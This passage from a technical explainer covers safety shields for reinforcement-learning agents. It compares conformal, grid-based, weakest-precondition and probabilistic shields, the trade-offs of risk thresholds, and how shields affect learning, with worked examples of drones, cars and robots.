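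The researchers computed the robot's chances of failing, getting stuck or completing up to 30 steps for sets with 95%, 99% and 99.5% coverage. The robot is stuck when no action is acceptable for every state in the set. For example, it can get stuck at the far left of the taxiway if the set includes both a heading to the left and a heading to the right. If it is heading left, it has to turn right, because going straight or turning left ends the run. If it is heading right, turning right rotates it too far, so no command is acceptable for both headings.

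The conformal shield generally lowered the chance of failure compared with a shield that relied on a single estimate. At 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and was more likely to complete its run. At 99% and 99.5%, where the sets were larger, the robot was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield. The lower failure rates at these settings are partly due to the robot stopping early, which gives it fewer chances to fail. The analysis also draws the perception error independently at each step, but consecutive images from a real camera may well share errors, for example when they are taken in the same glare.

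#### What the conformal shield guarantees

The paper's abstract presents "local safety" as a result of the method. Scarbro and colleagues want to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action keeps the later risk within λ, assuming perfect perception from then on, but they do not prove this. Conformal prediction needs calibration images from the situations the robot will meet, and the shield changes those situations. The researchers suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave this to future work.

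Even if the local guarantee held, its errors would add up. If the sets have exactly 95% coverage and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one set in 30 misses the true state is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Most misses would probably do no harm, but the shield cannot detect them.

The paper does prove a global guarantee for agents with perfect perception. If the starting state is safe and the agent never gets stuck, its chance of failing within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 10%, this limit is 65% for ten steps and 96% for thirty. With λ at zero, the limit is zero for any number of steps, as under the worst-case rule.

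The condition about getting stuck is strong. Scarbro and colleagues construct a case with perfect perception in which an allowed action leads almost certainly to a state where nothing is allowed. A shield built from the safe set never leads the agent into such a state, but a conformal shield can, because it combines verdicts worked out for agents with perfect sight. On the slippery platform, for example, it can let the robot move from cell 1 to {2, 3}, where no action passes.

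### Cells instead of points

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the backward computation can't go through them one at a time. It can go through regions. For a region C and an action a, the reachable set contains every state that can follow from any point in C, whatever disturbances the model allows:

Reach(C, a) = { s′ : s′ is in T(s, a) for some s in C }.

If a car is travelling at between 10 and 11 metres per second and one step of braking slows it by between 0.4 and 0.6, its speed after that step can be anywhere from 9.4 to just under 10.6.

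*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. The method divides the state space into a grid and treats each cell as one state of a safety game. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any cell that overlaps the reachable set. A cell counts as bad if it contains any bad point, and the safe cells are the safe set of this game.

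A single action has to work for every point in the cell. If the left half requires braking and the right half requires accelerating, the cell fails, as {2, 3} did on the platform. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield safe for the cells is also safe for the original system.

#### Why coarse cells block too much

Suppose the grid for the braking car has cells 1 metre per second wide. From the cell 10–11, the car can reach speeds in two cells, 9–10 and 10–11. The environment may pick 10–11 at every step, so in this game the brakes might never slow the car down. If there is a wall ahead, the shield treats braking as ineffective.

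The real car could not do this, because to stay in the cell it would have to end each step in the lower part and begin the next one at the top. The grid records only which cell the car is in, so any slowing within the cell is lost. If cells are no wider than 0.4 metres per second, every braking step takes the car to a lower cell and this no longer happens.

In the master's thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, which preceded the group's paper, Brorholt (2022) found that coarser grids made the shield rule out more actions, sometimes leaving no safe action at the start. A finer grid can help, but halving the cell width in four dimensions produces sixteen times as many cells.

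The group's standard example is a bouncing ball that loses 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every tenth of a second, a player can try to hit it, which works only if the ball is at least four metres up. The ball must never come to rest. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the group's newer software tool, uses 1,430,000 cells for this example and reports that a coarser grid gives a less permissive shield or none at all. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool could then merge the cells into 2,972 regions without changing which actions the shield allows.

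A better choice of coordinates saved far more. When the researchers described the ball by its energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, 1,300 cells were enough, and the computation took 5 seconds instead of 218. This is probably because a ball in free flight keeps the same energy, so it stays in one energy band until it bounces or the player hits it. The grid therefore loses much less information at each step.

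#### What sampling gives up

For many of these systems, no algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly. Engineers can instead compute an over-approximation, which contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. The proof remains valid, but the computation is slow, and any impossible outcomes add to the pessimism.

Brorholt and colleagues instead sample n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate each point for one step, and record the cells in which the simulations end. A point between the samples may end in a cell that was not recorded, so the game can be missing transitions. The proof that safe cells make a safe system still holds, but it does not apply to a shield built this way.

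For the bouncing ball, they compared sampling with JuliaReach, a program that computes over-approximations. They tested the sampled shields with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might rarely attempt anything dangerous.

| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Tests found an unsafe run |
| 0.02 | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | Tests found no unsafe run |
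| 0.01 | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | Tests found no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Shield rejects the starting state |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

The proof took about 130 times as long as four-point sampling on the same grid and produced nearly the same shield. For many purposes sampling may be good enough. But Brorholt and colleagues ran a million test episodes, and even a million episodes without a failure are compatible, at 99% confidence, with a failure rate of about five per million. The ball is also an easy case for JuliaReach, because its equations of motion are linear.

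In their results for a voltage converter, two samples per dimension on the coarsest grid gave a shield that passed every test, but three or four gave one that rejected the starting state. More samples can only add transitions, so the first shield existed only because the sampling had missed some. Missed transitions make a shield too lenient, which here happened to offset the excess strictness caused by coarse cells, but that offset can't be relied on.

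Brorholt and colleagues' newer tool is even further from proof than the earlier method, which could sample random effects systematically or use their worst value, such as the bounce that slows the ball most. The newer tool samples these effects at random because detecting them automatically in its models proved difficult. Users can increase the number of repetitions, but the tool may still miss rare outcomes.

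### Working backwards through equations

A grid covers the whole state space in advance. SPICE, the method introduced by Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, avoids this by doing algebra from the current state whenever the agent proposes an action.

A weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If the program computes x + 1 and the output must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. SPICE treats the environment as the program. The input is the current state and the agent's next few actions, and the output must be a series of safe states.

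In this example, a car has a speed limit of 1. At each step, its speed v becomes v′ = v + 0.1a + ε, where a is the acceleration and ε is an unknown error between −0.01 and 0.01. The current speed is 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead.

1. The requirement is v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.
2. Replacing v₂ with v₁ + 0.1a₁ + ε gives a condition on v₁ and the second acceleration.
3. Replacing v₁ in the same way leaves only the current speed, the two accelerations and the errors.
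4. Setting each error to its worst value, 0.01, gives 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

The first inequality means that a₀ can be at most 0.9, and the second that a₀ + a₁ can be at most 0.8. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 1, SPICE replaces it with the nearest value that satisfies both. The paper gives 0.8, which assumes that the second acceleration cannot be negative. If the car can brake, 0.9 is allowed, because an acceleration of −0.1 at the next step brings the sum down to 0.8.

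The errors make the next speed a range instead of a single number, and the inequalities check the whole range at once. The check is fast because the equations are linear. For more complicated environments, SPICE uses a linear approximation around the current state and adds a margin for the approximation error.

SPICE's test is stricter than the safe set because it requires one fixed sequence of actions that works for every possible error, although the agent could adjust its second action after seeing the result of the first. The test is also weaker in one way, since it checks only a few steps, like any short lookahead.

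SPICE also learns its model, unlike REVEL, an earlier method that starts from a worst-case model and maintains a proof of safety throughout training. SPICE gathers data, fits a model, builds the shield from it and repeats. The agent explores without a shield in the first round because there is no model yet. After that, the guarantee is statistical. If the model's error exceeds its margin with probability at most δ at each step, the agent is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ.

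Anderson and colleagues counted violations during training on ten control tasks. On average, SPICE had 89% fewer than constrained policy optimization, a method that penalizes violations without blocking actions, and 73% fewer than a shield based on a learned safety critic. On a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, SPICE had 6 violations and the other two methods had more than 2,300 each. But on three other tasks, SPICE had more violations than the critic-based shield, including 286 against 137 on one task and 1,861 against 1,773 on another. The researchers suggest that the linear approximation was too rough for these tasks, or that the danger lay too many steps ahead.

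## Accepting a small risk instead of requiring certainty

Designers sometimes accept a small risk instead of applying the worst-case rule, either because no action is free of risk or because the risk-free actions achieve too little. A shield that does this needs a model with probabilities, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Keeping an agent within that limit is surprisingly difficult.

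### One decision at a red light

The simplest case is a single decision. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), Wen-Chi Yang works through the full driving example for the probabilistic logic shield. A car faces a red light with another vehicle to its right. Its sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle in front, 20% on the left and 50% on the right. Under the logic program's three crash rules, accelerating towards an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning left or right towards an obstacle on that side causes one with probability 0.4.

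Turning right is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80. The table lists the safety probability of each action and how often the agent would choose it before and after shielding.

| Action | Agent's own policy | Chance of staying safe | With the probabilistic shield | With the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 1.00 | 16.9% | 50% |
| Accelerate | 50% | 0.28 | 23.6% | 0% |
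| Brake | 10% | 1.00 | 16.9% | 50% |
| Turn left | 10% | 0.92 | 15.5% | 0% |
| Turn right | 20% | 0.80 | 27.0% | 0% |

The safety of the whole policy is the weighted average over its actions: 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.592. Without a shield, the car would crash about four times in ten.

The probabilistic shield multiplies the probability of each action by that action's safety, then divides by 0.592 so that the new probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't block any action here, but actions that are safer than average become more likely and the others become less likely. The new policy is safe with probability 0.76, so the car still crashes about one time in four.

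The strict rule allows only braking and doing nothing. It treats both as perfectly safe because the program has no crash rule for either. But doing nothing is not always safe, since a car still rolling towards a red light will run it.

Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe. If X is the safety of an action drawn from the agent's own policy, the policy's safety is the mean of X before reweighting and the mean of X² divided by the mean of X afterward. The improvement equals the variance of X divided by its mean, which is never negative.

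The improvement is therefore small if the agent nearly always picks the same action. If it accelerated 99% of the time and braked otherwise, reweighting would reduce acceleration only to 96.5% and raise the policy's safety from 28.7% to 30.5%. The guarantee is relative to the agent's own policy and sets no upper limit on the risk.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with a shield that rounds each sensor reading to yes or no. This shield is less strict than the worst-case rule because it would round the 20% chance of an obstacle on the left down to zero and let the car turn left. In a car-racing game where the agent had to stay off the grass, agents with the rounding shield broke the rule more often than those with no shield, even when the sensors were perfect. Their violation scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.84 against 0.60 on a smooth track and 0.67 against 0.55 on a curvier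 one. The sensors detected nearby grass but not the car's momentum.

Agents trained with the full probabilistic method, which combines reweighting with a penalty for unsafe policies during training, scored 0.21 and 0.17. With reweighting alone, they scored 0.58 and 0.32, so on the smooth track nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty.

A logic program can look further ahead, but it becomes larger and slower to evaluate. In a version of Pacman, extending the check from one step to three reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. Between one step and four, however, the compiled program grew more than 3,000-fold, and the time to evaluate it rose from a hundredth of a second to 27 seconds.

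Ascari and colleagues avoid this drawback with their learned critic, which rates whole stretches of road instead of single steps. They call each stretch an option and define its safety as the product of the safety of its steps, averaged over the ways it could unfold. For example, an option with three steps that are each 90% safe is 72.9% safe. The critic estimates this product from the one-step values that the logic program already provides, and the shield then reweights options as it would single actions.

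On the larger city map, this shield reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same options, even though the critic was still learning. But an engineer has to supply the options, and the method doesn't cap the total risk.

### Risk over a whole run

A risk threshold is meant to provide such a cap. Könighofer and colleagues allow an action if the agent could afterwards keep its probability of reaching a bad state within h steps (the horizon) to at most ε.

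The shield computes the lowest achievable risk for every state, starting from a horizon of zero, where the risk is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere. For each additional step, it averages the risk of the possible next states for every action and keeps the smallest result:

risk(s, h) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

Bad states keep a risk of 1 throughout. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Because the formula takes the minimum, it gives the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

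The horizon matters because small risks accumulate. Suppose a drone's motor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at every step, whatever the agent does. The chance of a failure is about 1% over 100 steps and 9.5% over 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the flight continues. A rule with an unlimited horizon would therefore reject every action, even if its risk limit were anywhere below 100%. Könighofer and colleagues therefore call such a rule almost as conservative as one that demands absolute safety.

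In a finite model, an agent can keep its unlimited-horizon risk below 100% only if it has some chance of reaching the worst-case safe set, where it can avoid risk for good. The delivery drone in cell 2A can reach this set by climbing above the roof, so its risk stays at 0.0125% however long it flies. If the safe set is empty, raising the risk threshold does not help, and the designers have to limit the horizon.

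Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting how far ahead the shield looks by the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs. In their demonstration, wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a risk threshold of 3% or 5%, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, staying slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone did. With a threshold of zero, it flew around the buildings.

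A threshold applied at every step does not cap the total risk over a run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that may have at most a 10% chance of reaching a bad state within four steps. At each step it can take a safe action or a risky one, and it can take the risky one once without exceeding the limit. If the risky action has an 8% chance of leading to a bad state, for example, taking it twice raises the total to 15.4%.

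The shield could allow B only if the agent has not already taken it. This keeps the total within the limit, but such policies are hard to compute, and they restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. The shield could also forbid B altogether, but in other models this can leave the agent with no permitted action even though acceptable policies exist.

Könighofer and colleagues allow B at every step because the agent could still take A from then on. They acknowledge that the agent may therefore take B every time. With a risk of 8% per step, four such steps bring the total risk to 28%, nearly three times the limit. The shield checks whether a sufficiently cautious continuation exists, but the agent doesn't have to follow it.

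### Why a shield cannot have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can both keep every agent's total risk within the threshold and leave alone every policy that already complies. At a threshold of zero, the worst-case shield does both.

Take a threshold of 50%. The five states are a start, two junctions, a safe end and a bad end. From the start, chance sends the agent to junction 1 or junction 2 with equal probability. At either junction, a careful action leads to the safe end and a reckless one leads to the bad end. An agent that always picks the same action at a given junction has one of four policies:

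| At junction 1 | At junction 2 | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0% | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 50% | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 50% | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 100% | No |

Suppose a shield leaves every complying policy unchanged. It then has to allow the reckless action at junction 1, because the agent may be following the second policy, and at junction 2, because the agent may be following the third. The shield therefore also leaves the fourth policy unchanged, and an agent following that policy ends in the bad state every time.

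If the shield blocks the reckless action at either junction, it interferes with a policy that complied. Replacing the action only some of the time still changes a complying policy.

Total risk depends on what the agent would do at both junctions, but a single run passes through only one. The second and fourth policies behave identically at junction 1, so in a run through that junction, even a shield with a perfect memory of the run could not tell them apart. With a threshold of zero, this doesn't matter, because the reckless action is unacceptable at either junction regardless of what the agent does at the other.

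The problem remains even when the threshold is low. Suppose an agent meets one of 100 equally likely junctions, each with a fatal option, and is allowed a 1% chance of crashing. An agent that takes the fatal option at only one junction crashes 1% of the time, so it complies. A shield that never interferes with such agents has to allow the fatal option at every junction, so it can't stop an agent that always takes that option and therefore always crashes.

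### Comparing each action with the safest one

Before this result, a common compromise was the δ-shield, which compares an action with the safest alternative. It multiplies the lowest risk achievable after the action by a number δ between 0 and 1, and allows the action if the result is no more than the lowest risk achievable from the current state. With δ at 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

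An example that Heck and colleagues use shows why this does not limit the total risk. The agent passes two forks in a row. At each, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash or a detour with no risk. The final stretch carries a 10% risk either way. The total risk is 10% with two detours, 19% with one shortcut and 27.1% with two. If the threshold is 20%, the agent should take at most one shortcut.

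With δ at 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts, because the lowest possible risk at each fork is 10% and a shortcut raises it to 19%, which is less than double. On a longer road with ten such forks, the shield would allow all ten shortcuts, and the total risk would reach 69%. With δ at 0.6, the shield blocks both shortcuts, although one would have been acceptable. No value of δ allows exactly one, because the δ-shield keeps no record of earlier choices and treats the two forks the same.

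The δ-shield can fail even with a single decision. If the safest action has a 20% risk and another has 28%, a shield with δ at 0.5 allows the second action despite a threshold of 20%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action, because any multiple of zero is zero. An additive version, which compares the difference in risk instead of the ratio, avoids the problem with zero but still sets no limit on total risk.

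### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep a running total of the agent's risk. A shield cannot observe what the agent would have done on other branches, so it has to rely on an assumption about those branches.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible everywhere else. For each choice, it records the increase in risk above the lowest possible level, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. It allows choices as long as the sum of these recorded values stays within the threshold minus the lowest possible risk from the start.

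On the road with two forks, the agent can initially add up to 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points of risk. The first shortcut adds 9 points, so the shield allows it. The second would add another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points, so the shield blocks it. This is the right answer, and the shield can find it because the road has only one way to continue without a crash.

The optimistic shield fails in the five-state model. The agent is allowed 50 points of risk, and a reckless action at junction 1 or junction 2 adds half of 100, or exactly 50. Each run stays within this limit on its own, so the shield allows the fourth policy, whose total risk is 100%. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never changes a complying policy, but it guarantees only that the agent's choices in any one run are consistent with some complying policy.

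The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on every other branch. It restricts the agent to the safest actions until the agent's choices have reduced the worst possible total to the threshold. On the road, the worst possible total is 27.1%, so the agent has to lower it by 7.1 points. Taking the first detour lowers it by 8.1 points, after which the agent may take the second shortcut. If the agent instead tosses a coin at the first fork, the total falls by only 4.05 points, so the shield intervenes.

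This shield guarantees that the total stays within the threshold, but it can be very restrictive. In the five-state model, it blocks the reckless action at both junctions, which leaves the agent with no risk even though the designers were willing to accept 50%.

### Dividing the risk between branches

A less restrictive safe shield could allow the reckless action at junction 1 and block it at junction 2, or the other way around. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if letting even one more policy through unchanged would make it unsafe.

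A model can have many saturated shields. In this model, a shield could also let the agent be reckless up to 30% of the time at junction 1 and up to 70% at junction 2. The total is then at most 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%. The mathematics doesn't favour one division over another, so the designers have to choose one or let the agent's behaviour determine it.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one. They build approximations from records of what an agent tried to do:

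1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a recorded choice, together with the history that led to it.
3. Work out the highest total risk that any agent could run if the shield also allowed this choice.
4. Keep the addition if that risk is within the threshold, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat with the next recorded choice.

Every shield in this sequence is safe, but the order of the records affects which actions the shields allow. If a record from junction 1 comes first, the shield allows the reckless action there and cannot allow any more risk at junction 2. A pointless risk early in the records can therefore rule out a more useful one later.

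The offline version works from an existing log. The online version starts without one and updates the shield after each episode (one complete run of the task). The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and can allow it from the next episode.

The shield waits until the end of an episode to update because updating sooner would be unsafe. Suppose it checked each new choice immediately and allowed it if there was enough risk left. It would let an agent at junction 1 be reckless, since nothing had yet used up the 50%. If chance had sent the agent to junction 2 instead, the shield would have let it be reckless there for the same reason. The fourth policy would therefore pass unchanged, as it does with the optimistic shield.

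### How much each shield let through

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks. One was a corridor, a grid of 5 by 3 cells with slippery ground and a pit. Two were drone deliveries past buildings and other drones, one on a small grid and the other on a large grid. The last was a power-management task in which the agent must serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states, and in all of them a sufficiently careful agent could avoid the bad states completely.

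For each task, the researchers used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. They measured, in 50-step episodes, the total risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. For the online shield, they estimated both from three simulations of a million steps each.

The table shows five of the combinations at a threshold of 20%. The "δ" columns refer to the additive version.

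| Task and agent | Risk with no shield | Let through: classical | Let through: δ | Risk: δ | Let through: online | Risk: online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% | 12.5% | 93.6% | 12.5% |
| Power, greedy | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% | 47.9% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| Power, timid | 6.3% | 98.1% | 100% | 6.3% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% | 24.0% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
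| Large drone grid, greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 13.9% | 73.3% | 19.7% |

The classical shield, which applies the worst-case rule, allowed 2% of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor and 98% of the timid agent's choices in power management. How much a strict rule restricts an agent therefore depends heavily on the task and the agent.

The corridor figure probably makes the strict rule look worse than it is. Two percent of 50 steps is one step, which suggests that the agent moved once and then kept proposing the same forbidden move. It might have learned to propose something else if it had been trained with a shield.

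At a risk threshold of 20%, the online shield let through 94% of the greedy agent's choices in the corridor. But the agent's own risk was 12.5%, so it already met that threshold, and an ideal shield would not have intervened. At a threshold of 10%, the online shield let through only 20% of the agent's choices. At 5%, it let through 2%, the same as the classical shield.

An engineer could find out how the δ-shield would behave in a task only by measuring the result. In power management, it blocked none of the greedy agent's actions, even at a threshold of 1%, and the risk stayed at 47.9%. On the large drone grid, it was both safe and more permissive than the online shield. The original multiplicative version behaved exactly like the classical shield because the lowest possible risk was zero in every task.

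The other two designs performed much as the theory predicts. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as the classical one. The optimistic shield blocked very little. With the random agent in the corridor and a threshold of 20%, it allowed every choice, and the risk was about 73%.

In some tasks, the online shield blocked choices even though the risk was well below the threshold. In power management, the timid agent's risk was only 6.3%, yet the shield kept blocking about 2% of its choices. A likely reason is that the shield stores each choice with its complete history, so it learns little when histories seldom repeat. A version that looked only at the current state allowed all of that agent's choices. In the corridor, though, this version allowed 73.5% of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 93.6% for the online shield.

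The computing requirements were modest. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions a second with 50-step episodes, although longer episodes slowed it down. Its memory use reached about 430 megabytes, while the classical shield never used more than about 11. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps.

### Making the agent plan its risks

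The five-state problem arises because the shield has no information about the agent's plans for the other junction. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to provide that information. They add a number to every state, the remaining risk allowance q, which starts at the threshold. With each action, the agent also requests an allowance for each possible next state.

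The shield ensures that the new allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, average no more than q. It also ensures that each state's allowance is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, because the agent could not keep to a smaller one.

In the five-state model, the agent starts with a risk allowance of 50%. It can assign 100% to junction 1 and 0% to junction 2, or 30% and 70%, but not 100% to both. At either junction, it must keep to the allowance it chose earlier. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns shields that see only the agent's choices during the run.

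Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the threshold during and after training. They also prove that the best policy under this shield earns as much reward as the best compliant policy, provided the shield has the exact lowest risk for each state. In practice, the shield uses estimates that are slightly too high, because an estimate that is too low could make the agent accept a risk allowance it cannot stay within. As the estimates improve, the reward approaches that of the best compliant policy, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

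The method requires the probabilities of all safety-relevant transitions, and the agent has to learn to manage its risk allowance as well as perform its task. An engineer therefore can't simply attach this shield to an agent that has already been trained. The experiments used risk thresholds from 0.1% to 5% in models with up to about 100,000 states, and the agents stayed within these limits throughout training.

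The limit applies to each episode separately. In one task, the agent had to avoid bombs on a grid, and the limit was 5%. It trained for 25,000 steps in episodes of at most 100 steps, so there were at least 250 episodes. With a 5% risk in each, the guarantee would allow an average of at least 12 explosions during training.

### When a small risk is acceptable

Yang begins the AIhub article with the objection that many people, told that "99 out of 100 journeys are safe", would ask what happened on the other one. A low probability does not lessen the harm to the person who suffers it, and some harms are so bad that designers may refuse any avoidable chance of them. Könighofer and colleagues agree that absolute guarantees can be essential in some applications.

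The case against the strict rule is that it treats a one-in-a-billion failure like a likely one. Sensors and motors sometimes fail, and a shield that assumes they may fail at every step can find no safe action at all. On the simulated taxiway, for example, every state counted as dangerous under the worst-case rule. A designer then has to accept some risk, change the system or not use it. Even when the strict rule allows some actions, they may not let the agent do its job. Yang notes that driving at 5 kilometres an hour is safe most of the time, but it is too slow for passengers who want to reach their destination.

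This disagreement is partly about values, but it also depends on facts about the application, such as how often the agent will run and how much harm a crash would do. A company that makes 1,000 deliveries a day, each with a 1% risk of a crash, can expect about ten crashes a day. The company may accept that if a crash means a broken propeller, but it should not if a crash means an injured pedestrian.

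Another consideration is how well the designers know the probabilities. If the chance of a gust on the delivery grid is 10% instead of the estimated 5%, the risk in cell 2A rises eightfold, from 0.0125% to 0.1%. A shield with a threshold of 0.05% would have accepted the cell by mistake, but the worst-case verdict would not change.

Designers can also apply different rules to different harms. They could compute the worst-case safe set for collisions with people, remove every action that might take the agent outside it, and then apply a risk threshold for property damage to the remaining actions. This works only if the collision rule leaves at least one action available.

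## What a strict rule does to learning

A strict shield can reduce the number of violations an agent commits during training. The agent may also learn faster, because it skips situations that could only end badly. But its final reward may be lower, because the shield blocks some useful actions.

If the model is right, the proof guarantees that the agent won't violate the safety rule. The rule's effects on learning speed and reward depend on the task, so researchers have to measure them.

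A maximally permissive shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the agent can still learn the best policy that never risks a violation. If the agent earns less reward than that policy would, either it has not learned well or its shield blocks more than the rule requires. Any difference in reward between that policy and the best policy overall is due to the rule itself.

A worst-case rule can substantially reduce the reward an agent earns. Suppose the agent gains 1 for a delivery, loses 1 for a crash and loses 0.01 for every step. Ignoring the steps both routes share, a direct route with crash probability p earns 1 − 2p on average, and a risk-free detour of 20 extra steps earns 0.8. An agent that maximizes reward therefore prefers the direct route whenever p is below 10%, but the worst-case rule forbids that route unless p is zero.

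### A hostile drone and a windy grid

Könighofer and colleagues ran two experiments with different results. Both used pre-shields and the same learning algorithm, a masked version of proximal policy optimization with default settings.

In one experiment, the agent flew a delivery drone on a grid that it shared with a second drone, which the shield's model treated as an opponent. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each collision and a small penalty for each step. Averaged over five runs, the agent without a shield eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it had many collisions while learning. The shielded agent had none and needed only a fraction of the training time. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone, so the agent only had to learn the way to the target.

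In the experiment with wind, shields with risk thresholds of 3% and 5% let the drone fly between the buildings, while the zero-tolerance shield sent it on a longer route around them. The agent with the zero-tolerance shield ended with a lower reward than the other two. With either of the tolerant shields, the agent also learned faster and earned a higher reward than it did without a shield. Violations during training fell as the threshold fell.

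An agent can earn more with a shield than without one because the shield can help it find a better policy. The unshielded drone was free to fly the same route as the shielded one, but it settled on the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, where the risk of a crash was relatively high.

How much a strict rule reduces performance depends on whether a good risk-free route exists. The drone could avoid its opponent and still deliver efficiently, but in the wind the only risk-free route was a long detour.

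### Results from other environments

Pranger and Könighofer reported similar experiments in June 2026. They used their own MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery tiles and other moving agents to a popular library of grid environments. They averaged each result over five runs.

In one environment, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. It earned 1 at the goal, lost 1 if the adversary caught it and lost 0.01 per step. With a shield set to a threshold of zero, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the adversary, its reward stayed low, and the number of catches rose steadily throughout training. The adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield's model allowed it to move in any way. The shield was therefore stricter than necessary, but the agent could still do the task.

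The other environment had a cliff above lava, with tilted tiles on which the agent slipped north or south with probability 0.1. With a shield threshold of 1% or 0.1%, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept slipping into the lava until the end of training. Pranger and Könighofer did not try a threshold of zero on the cliff, so this result supports low tolerances rather than the worst-case rule.

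The earliest experiments, which Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2017, found no loss of reward at all:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On one grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and on another it had to avoid a second robot that circled the centre. Shielded robots tended to learn faster.
- **A simulated car.** The car had to drive clockwise around a block without touching the walls. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended.
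- **Seaquest.** In this submarine game, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The agent's performance did not change.
- **The hot-water tank.** Agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

Apparently none of these tasks required the agent to take a risk to do well. They show that a strict rule can leave performance unharmed, but they do not cover tasks like the windy grid, where the rule lowers it.

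Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield can slow learning. Visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalize, and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

### Which action gets the reward

When a post-shield replaces an action, what the agent learns depends on which action the designer credits with the reward. The effect is easiest to see in Q-learning, a common algorithm in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total later reward for each action a in each state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

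Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose a car is heading for a cliff, all estimates are zero and α is 0.1. The agent proposes driving on, but the shield brakes instead. The reward is −1 for the lost time. The table shows the estimates after this step.

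| What the agent updates | Q for braking | Q for driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed action | 0 | −0.1 |
| Only the executed action | −0.1 | 0 |
| Both, with the same reward | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both, with a penalty of −100 for the proposal | −0.1 | −10 |

In the top row, the agent doesn't know that a shield exists, so it wrongly attributes the result of braking to driving on. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the executed action, which gives an accurate estimate for braking. But driving on keeps its initial value and now looks better than braking, so the agent will probably propose it again. This does no harm while the shield is there. Only the penalty in the bottom row gives the agent a strong reason to avoid driving on.

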